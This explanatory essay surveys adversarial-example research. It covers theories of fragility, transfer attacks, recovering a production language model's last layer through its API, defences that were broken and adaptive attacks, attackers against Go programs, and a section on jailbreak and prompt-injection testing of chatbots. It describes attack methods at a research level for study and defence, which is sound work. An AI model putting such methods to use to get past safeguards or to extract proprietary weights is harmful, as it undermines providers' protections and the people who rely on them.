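*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so a program can compute exactly where one piece ends and the next begins. If near-linearity were the full explanation, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece, but they did not. The networks also bent more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is strong evidence against the literal version of the explanation but weaker evidence against a looser version, since a function can bend many times and still rise.

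Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. They claim that photographs contain many useful but non-robust features that people don't notice. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn to use these features too.

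In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers picked a random label for each CIFAR-10 training photograph and altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. They then filed the photograph under the new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now count as a "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

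Because the labels were random, the visible content of the training pictures could hardly have helped the new network. In a harder version, all pictures of a class had the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information that a network can use to tell cats from dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the only possible cause. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. Other evidence suggests that removing the fragile features does not remove the problem. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the features that a robust network used, and ordinary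 training on the resulting data produced a fairly robust classifier. But according to a later paper from the University of Iowa, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that networks trained on such data are still highly fragile under stronger attacks.

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. It attributes adversarial fragility to the network, which bases its decision on a small part of the available evidence.

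Suppose every image consists of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 1 in the first class and all equal to −1 in the second. The two images are 200 apart in the ℓ2 norm. A classifier that picks the nearer one is the most robust possible, and it gives the correct answer after any change smaller than 100. A classifier that uses only the first number is just as accurate on unaltered images, but an attacker can fool it by changing that number by slightly more than 1. The most robust classifier therefore withstands changes 100 times as large, or √d times as large when each image has d numbers.

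Gao and colleagues proved that some linear networks have a similar weakness. In their first theorem, a network classifies d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label, and must output 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. Each label's score must be 0 for all the other points, so it can depend only on the small part of its own point that no combination of the others could produce. An attacker only has to change that part. A change of roughly constant size is enough however large d becomes, while the change needed to fool a nearest-point classifier grows with √d.

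This also addresses a weakness in the linear explanation. Worst-case changes do more damage than random ones to almost any classifier, including the best possible one, so the difference in damage alone can't explain why neural networks do so much worse than the best possible classifier.

The theory predicts how small an attack can be from the angle between the gradient and the direct line to the other class. In 18 trained linear networks with 12 inputs, the predicted attack size averaged 0.328 of the size needed to fool the best classifier, and the measured figure was 0.365. Gao and colleagues also tested a large network on photographs of English springers and Afghan hounds. The attacks needed only 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs, against predictions of 3% to 8%. But they tested only four pairs, and one prediction was too low by a factor of more than two. The detailed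 theorems are mostly about linear networks and artificial data, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation, so this evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as "the root cause".

The University of Iowa (2026) announced the work as evidence that neural networks are "fundamentally limited" with high-dimensional data. Lu, one of the lead researchers, described fragility as a mathematical consequence of what a trained network does with its features. That claim is narrower than "if math can make something, math can break it."

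The Iowa group has argued since 2019 that compression makes fragility unavoidable (Xie, Yi and colleagues, *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*). In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues found a related effect in networks whose structure makes them easy to shrink. That structure can create a few highly sensitive directions inside the network, which an attacker can exploit.

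*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* explains adversarial examples by comparing the set of images that a network places in a class with the natural images of that class. By one measure, the natural images vary in only about ten dimensions, while the network's set varies in far more. A set with so many dimensions can pass close to almost any image, including images of something else.

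These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Gao and colleagues argue that a fragile feature in the data may be a fragment of a robust one, and a network that depends on the fragment would look fragile under either theory. All of the accounts are consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because they attribute the fragility to the data or to how people build and train networks.

### Attacks that transfer between models

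An attacker without the weights can often train a similar model, attack it, and use the resulting images on the real target. This method, called transfer, extends the search claim to some black-box settings.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that attacks transfer because different models learn similar things. An alteration can still work if it doesn't follow the target's gradient exactly. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier has the same weights except that 2,000 of the 10,000 have the opposite sign. The attack on the first classifier now moves the second one's score in the intended direction through 8,000 weights and in the opposite direction through 2,000. The total change is 0.6 instead of 1.0, which is still 60 times the typical effect of random changes.

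When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging several models doesn't prevent these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, and the combination still misclassified 87.9% of images designed to fool just one of them.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the similarity to the training data. Models trained on similar photographs learn the same fragile features, so an attack that changes those features works on all of them. To test this, they trained five network designs on the apparently mislabelled pictures, this time made with a single source network. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

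However, an attack built from one model's gradients does not always work well on another. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs and fell to 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% with gradients from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy that had only ordinary training.

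*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depends on the pair of source and target models rather than on the attack or the target alone. Sharing a basic network design mattered more for one attack, while sharing training data and pretraining (the general training before a model is trained for a specific task) mattered more for another. Many developers start from the same free pretrained networks, so an attacker can make a good guess about what to copy. The result also means that a defender can't conclude much from a failed transfer attack, since the attacker may have chosen the wrong source model.

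*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's inputs from attacks on its internal numbers. Two models may represent the same picture or sentence with different internal numbers, so an attack on one model's internal numbers usually doesn't work on another model. Such attacks did work across language models that developers had adapted from the same starting model and whose internal numbers remained closely aligned.

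### Recovering part of a language model

Besides gradients, an attacker can exploit a simple algebraic property of language models to learn some of their weights.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for each possible next token. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of h internal numbers, where h is called the width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. One version of LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

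Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, a and b, and gives three tokens the scores a, b and a + b. Anyone who sees enough lists of scores will notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two, and can conclude that the model has only two internal numbers. Geometrically, the lists all lie on a two-dimensional plane in three-dimensional space. Similarly, the score lists of a real model with h internal numbers lie in a space of at most h dimensions, and an attacker can use linear algebra to measure the dimension of that space from the scores alone.

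The same calculation recovers the last layer, but only up to a change of coordinates. In the tiny model, the internal numbers could instead be a + b and a − b, and different weights in the last layer would then produce identical scores.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this property to find the widths of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

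| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for attacks that the researchers chose not to run, to protect the weights. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two newest models. The layers they did recover were almost identical to the real ones after allowing for the change of coordinates, and they later deleted the data. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024).

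The attack depended on two options that providers offered to developers. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Removing both options would inconvenience some customers who use them legitimately. A provider could also allow each option but not the combination, which made the attack about ten times cheaper.

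A developer could remove the algebraic property by adding a nonlinear stage near the end of the model, though this would make the model less efficient. The property therefore comes from a common design and isn't inherent to language models.

The attack exposed some secret weights but did not make the models give wrong or harmful answers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning one layer, and no obvious way to reach the layers before it, because those are nonlinear. The remaining uncertainty about coordinates may also be hard to remove. Providers often store weights as rounded numbers, which could in principle identify the correct version, but finding it is NP-hard in general, like the problems behind some encryption schemes. Particular cases could still be easy.

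### When the equations do not help

Gradient attacks show that anyone with the weights of an ordinarily trained image classifier can find small input changes that cause errors, using little computation. Attackers sometimes don't need the weights, because changes found on one model can also fool another. The recovery of a model's last layer supports a similar claim about secret parameters, for models with the usual design and an interface that reveals enough information.

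Neither result covers every model. An attacker facing the sign rule knows exactly which way to push but cannot push far enough with a budget smaller than 1. A gradient gives no useful direction against the signature-checking classifier of Garg and colleagues, because an almost correct forgery fails just as completely as a random one.

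## The record of broken and surviving defences

Another argument for the slogan is that researchers keep breaking newly proposed defences against adversarial examples, so it seems reasonable to expect the next one to fail too. Much of the evidence comes from three studies, which together examined 32 defences, mostly for image classifiers, and broke 30 of them at least partly.

### Detectors that attackers could avoid

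Early attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so several research groups tried to detect and reject the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know a detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its weights, and the third knew how the developers had trained it but had to develop the attack on a copy.

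Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. An attacker who knew exactly how they worked beat all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One detector was a digit classifier trained to give altered digits an eleventh label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the altered digits from an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, treating the extra label as one more answer to avoid, they succeeded every time. The average change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 in the ℓ2 norm. The network had learned to recognise the alterations that one attack on another network produced, and an attacker could easily produce different ones.

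An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A test without one measures how well a defence resists images meant to fool a different model, so almost any change to a model can look like an improvement.

### Defences that hid the gradient

In 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers on defences that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had not been proven to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker.

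A simple case is a defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image enters the network. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction in which to change the pixel. But changing it from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, a bigger change than the attacker made. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding did not happen, because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original.

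Other defences made random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient was different every time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs. Some defences passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The researchers rewrote the problem to avoid those repeated calculations.

The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They reduced accuracy to 0% on four of the defended networks, to 5% and 9% on two others, and to 55% on the partly broken one.

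The original tests sometimes contained signs that the attack was faulty. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and knowing the weights should never make an attacker worse off. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one has probably got stuck. An attacker who can change the picture without limit can replace it entirely and should succeed every time, so a lower success rate suggests a fault in the attack.

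### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Developers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Most of the defences added no robustness. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

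Many of the tests described as adaptive were not really adapted to the defence being tested. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Others had the attack maximise a number that could rise without the network making a mistake, so even a perfect search for its highest value might have missed existing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried and used only well-known tools.

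One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was intended to hide gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why this fails. It keeps only the largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump unpredictably when the image changes slightly. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one version to 0.16%.

Weak attacks also made adversarial training less effective. Several developers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either method alone. Many of these combinations were less robust than ordinary adversarial training, because the networks had been trained against an attack that rarely found real weaknesses.

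### Adversarial training

Both of the ICLR defences that Athalye and colleagues failed to break were forms of adversarial training. One was developed by Mądry and colleagues, who had reported 45.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure only slightly, to 44.04% on the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

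Later versions of adversarial training have done much better. These are the leaderboard's figures for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
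| Best from 2024, and still first | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 network first. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a new training aid raised a smaller network's score from 67.31% to 67.86%.

MeanSparse, an extra component for the network now in first place, seemed to raise that network's accuracy under attack to a record 75.28%. An attack designed against MeanSparse then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly less than the network achieves without MeanSparse. *RobustBench*, the paper by the leaderboard's creators, anticipated such cases and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that developers don't simply learn to beat AutoAttack.

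Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at this budget, the robust networks' accuracy on such photographs was on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Adversarial training also works less well on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the robust networks averaged only 32.12% accuracy under attack.

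Adversarial training is therefore a counterexample to the idea that every defence fails once someone attacks it properly. It doesn't refute the search claim, because the best network still gets 26% of the attacked photographs wrong, and an attacker who can choose the photograph needs only one of those errors.

### A possible ceiling at 90%

The leading network came from a study of how far adversarial training could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial image data, and fitted the results to a formula. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, it would be

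L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but E stays constant. The estimated E corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack, a limit that no amount of extra computing would raise.

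Even getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics chips. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computing as the leading network used. The estimate extrapolates a long way from one family of networks and one style of training, so it is weak evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and network designs.

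To find out why there should be a ceiling, they also showed three people and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network got wrong. The people often got them wrong too. Assuming the people would have labelled all the other attacked photographs correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their original labels. Some were too unclear to recognise. In others, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, so most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. Without these 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

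The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attacks were aimed at the network, so the results don't show how well people would do against images designed to fool them. The finding still matters for the existence claim. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels are far apart, but a change within the budget can apparently still turn some of them into new pictures that people would label differently, in which case a network that changes its answer has arguably not failed.

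### Go programs that lose to weak players

Image classifiers may be hard to make robust because they aren't good enough at their task. The board game Go offers a test of this idea, since the best programs play far better than any human. An attacker can make only legal moves, and a loss is a clear failure.

Researchers had already trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights. It lost to human amateurs, but beat KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the attacker captured it. People can learn to use this trick, and can easily teach a beginner to avoid it.

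Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions with these rings to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues themselves put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. They also built a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Then they trained new attackers against each one. The more continuations a program explores before a move, the better it plays, so the table includes this number:

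| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
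| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs nearly always beat the attackers they had trained against, but new attackers usually found another version of the ring trick that looked almost the same to people. The 91% result came from a different trick, in which KataGo kept giving away two stones for no reason. Training that attacker took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo, and training the attacker with the 81% win rate took less than 5%.

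The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps won only 4% when it used 4,096, and more training didn't help. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack took little computing compared with finding it. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

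These results are good evidence that great skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't show that a robust Go player is impossible. Go is a finite game in which both players can see everything, so a perfect strategy exists that no opponent could exploit. Nobody knows how to compute this strategy, but because it exists, the weakness must come from how people build and train Go programs rather than from the game itself.

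### How far the induction goes

The three studies of defences allow a rough estimate of the chance that the next defence will be broken. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again as (s + 1)/(n + 2), if it has happened s times in n trials. With 30 of 32 defences broken, this gives 31/34, or about 91%.

The estimate applies only to defences like those in the sample, which was far from random. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and Athalye and colleagues left out two that came with proofs. The failures were not independent either, since seven of them had the same cause. The record is a strong reason to doubt a new defence whose only support is that its developers failed to break it. It has almost no bearing on a defence with a proof, because a correct proof covers every attack within the stated budget, including attacks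 nobody has thought of.

The adversarially trained networks have no such proof, so someone may yet find an attack that lowers their scores. But the people who broke the other defences tried to break these networks too, using attacks designed for the purpose, and failed. That is much stronger evidence of robustness than a developer's own tests.

### Language models and the cost of an attack

The record for language models looks similar so far. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse, and prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system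 they examined.

Testing these defences is also harder. An image classifier's developer can use gradients to search automatically for the worst input, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automatic searches work poorly on text and that human experts still find the best attacks. A developer who runs only automatic tests is therefore likely to overestimate a defence.

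Even so, some attacks now take much longer. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that in 2026 the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

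The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's testing team, reports that jailbreaking takes from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but ten minutes for other harmful ones. The speaker attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models, which fits the Go results. Defences for models with public weights have improved much less, because attackers can change the weights to remove the guardrails.

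A test by the research group FAR.AI found even larger differences between models, measured in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of spending. However, the search only combined techniques that were already public, and FAR.AI presents it as a minimum standard. The history of image defences is a reason to wait for attacks designed for those two models before judging them robust.

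Making attacks harder matters even if every system is eventually broken, because the search claim is about attacks that are worth the effort. Someone acting on impulse may give up after ten minutes, and a long series of attempts gives a company more time to notice. Six hours of work would hardly deter a determined group with an expert to spare. Adding fewer than six bits to a cipher's key makes an attacker's search 40 times as long, but nobody has found an equally easy way to make jailbreaking harder.

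In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) take from computer security the lesson that defenders can't stay ahead while new attacks require far fewer resources than new defences. They recommend large early investments in defence to change that balance. But one company's investment may not be enough, because an attacker who wants dangerous information and doesn't care which model it comes from will target the least protected model that can provide it.

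## Geometry theorems that say errors must lie nearby

A theorem could prove that the next defence will fail, which a record of broken defences can't. In 2018 several research groups proved that, under certain conditions, almost every input lies close to one that fools the classifier, however the classifier works. If real images met those conditions, the existence claim would be true of image classifiers in general. The proofs use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size.

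### Concentration of measure

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture is black or white, about half of the possible pictures have at least 5,000 black pixels. We will call these the dark pictures.

Changing at most 200 pixels, or 2% of the picture, is enough to turn nearly any other picture into a dark one. The number of black pixels usually differs from 5,000 by only about 50, and fewer than one picture in 30,000 has fewer than 4,800.

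No set containing half the pictures is harder to reach than the dark pictures. So if any rule, however complicated, picks out half the pictures, changing at most 200 pixels is enough to move almost any picture into that half.

Spheres behave the same way. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, about 55% of the surface is in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. In 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a small colour photograph, at most one point in seven million is farther away than that. A hemisphere is again the worst case among sets that cover half the surface.

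### Errors on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a task in which the right answer is unambiguous. Each input is a point, given by 500 numbers, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent still found errors by moving points only along their original sphere, so that the right answer stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When the inputs had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

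The researchers then proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, although their designs were very different.

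But the theorem only applies to classifiers that make errors, and this task can be solved without any. A program can compute the point's distance from the centre and check whether it is more than 1.15. Moving a point by less than 0.15 never changes the program's answer.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that makes no errors. It squares 500 numbers computed from the input, multiplies each square by a weight, and checks whether the total exceeds 1. Its answers are always correct if every weight is between 0.59 and 1, and after training on 50 million points, all of them were. After training on one million points, more than 300 weights were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

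This is possible because a random point has a small component in each of the 500 directions, so weights that are too high offset weights that are too low. An attacker can pick a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along one direction. If the weight for that direction is 1.2, that point gets a total of 1.2, and the network classifies it as being on the outer sphere. Ordinary training doesn't reliably prevent this, because it optimizes average performance. When the researchers started the network with perfect weights and kept training it, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

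*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same task that compares distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Concentration of measure makes these distances predictable, so here it helps the defender.

### From the sphere to other spaces

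*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. The coin-toss pictures can illustrate the two steps of the proof.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of pictures wrong, and suppose at least half of all pictures are more than b changes from every error. Almost every picture would then be within b changes of one of these pictures, and for a large enough b, the exceptions would be less than 1% of all pictures. Since errors make up 1%, at least one error would be within b changes of one of these pictures, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all pictures must be within b changes of an error. Because that group is so large, a few more changes are enough to reach an error from almost any picture.

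If inputs are made of n independent parts and a model's error rate is μ, at least a fraction 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ of inputs can be turned into errors by changing at most b parts. For pictures with 10,000 independent pixels and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 304 pixels is enough for 99% of the pictures.

This result requires the error region to have a minimum probability, which depends on the budget. Some summaries require only that the region is not empty, which isn't enough. If the classifier gets exactly one picture wrong, a random picture will differ from that one in about 5,000 pixels, so no small change will turn one into the other. The minimum can be very small, though, because b grows only slowly as errors become rarer.

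The theorem covers spheres, cubes, bell-curve distributions and shuffled lists. It doesn't automatically cover photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs form a concentrated space.

They also applied the theorem to training data, where its assumptions are easier to accept. Researchers routinely assume that training examples are drawn independently from the same source, much like the coin-toss pixels. Suppose a developer draws 50,000 examples at random, and the model trained on them has a 1% chance of misclassifying a particular picture. An attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 680 of the examples, even if every replacement is correctly labeled. The attacker has to know the whole training set, and the proof doesn't provide a practical way to choose the replacements.

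For attacks on inputs, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proved that an attacker can find a nearby error in polynomial time, not only that one exists, when the parts of an input are independent and the error rate is not negligible. Random changes almost never find such errors, as with the linear classifier described earlier. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows that this can hold even when the random changes are much larger than the attack. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general framework around the distinction between failures that exist nearby and those that a particular attack can reach.

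### Images in a cube

If every number in an image is between 0 and 1, the image is a point in a cube with one dimension per number. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about such cubes that applies even to classifiers that make no errors.

Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, and pick a random image from that class. The probability that the classifier either gets the image wrong or changes its answer after some alteration of ℓ2 size at most ε is at least

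1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

U is the class's peak density. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and it is higher if the images crowd into part of it. (The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent. This is a typo, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected from the proof.)

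With U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is about 0.007, so the probability is at least 0.993. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a change of size 1 is small. It is equivalent to moving every number by 0.018, and two random points in this cube are typically more than 22 apart.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose the peak density grows with the number of dimensions as exp(0.01n). With n = 3,072, U is about 2 × 10^13. At ε = 1 the formula now gives a lower bound of minus 150 billion on the probability, which is useless because no probability is below zero. The bound stays negative until ε reaches about 3, but at ε = 3.5 the theorem covers all but about one image in 50,000.

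A class doesn't have to be very compact to have a density this high. For example, it could fill a smaller cube in which each number is limited to 99% of its range. In 3,072 dimensions, that 1% reduction shrinks the volume by a factor of more than 20 trillion.

Yet this class is almost as exposed as one that fills the whole cube, because the two cubes are very close together. Multiplying every number in a random image by 0.99 moves the image only about 0.32 and puts it inside the smaller cube. A class can therefore be exposed even when the bound is useless.

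The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ budgets that most experiments use. Suppose a classifier checks only whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. If images are spread evenly over the cube, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.031 can flip the answer for only about 6% of images, however many other pixels there are, so no theorem that covers every classifier on the cube can guarantee a higher percentage.

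### When the right answer is sensitive

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem can apply to perfect classifiers because any change of label counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose one class fills half of the cube evenly and another class fills the other half. U is then 2, and at ε = 1 the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.986. An attacker can therefore change even a perfect classifier's answer for nearly every image. But the altered images are in the other half of the cube, so the new answers are correct.

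As with the sign rule, whether such a change counts as a failure depends on the definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the usual definitions nearly always agree for tiny changes to ordinary photographs, because the right answer stays the same.

When a task is itself sensitive, a small change to the input can change the right answer, so a change in the model's output is not necessarily an error. Suppose a program has to report whether a picture contains an odd or even number of black pixels. Changing any one pixel changes the right answer, so an accurate model must change its output too, and a model that resisted such changes would be wrong half the time. Similarly, adding the word "not" to a sentence should change what a language model does with it. The claim that a nearby input changes the model's output is interesting only when the difference between the inputs should not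 have mattered.

### Small, well-separated classes

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class in the data has nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is very near its surface. In a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, only about one part in 26 trillion of the volume is more than 0.01 from the surface. An image is safe from an attacker only if it is further from the edge of its class's region than the attacker can move it. So if most images of a class are safe, most of them must lie in this tiny core.

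Compactness is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region, so Pal and colleagues also require the regions to be well separated. If both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists. Their theorem resembles the one by Yang and colleagues about classes at least 2r apart, but it allows a small share of the images to be exceptions.

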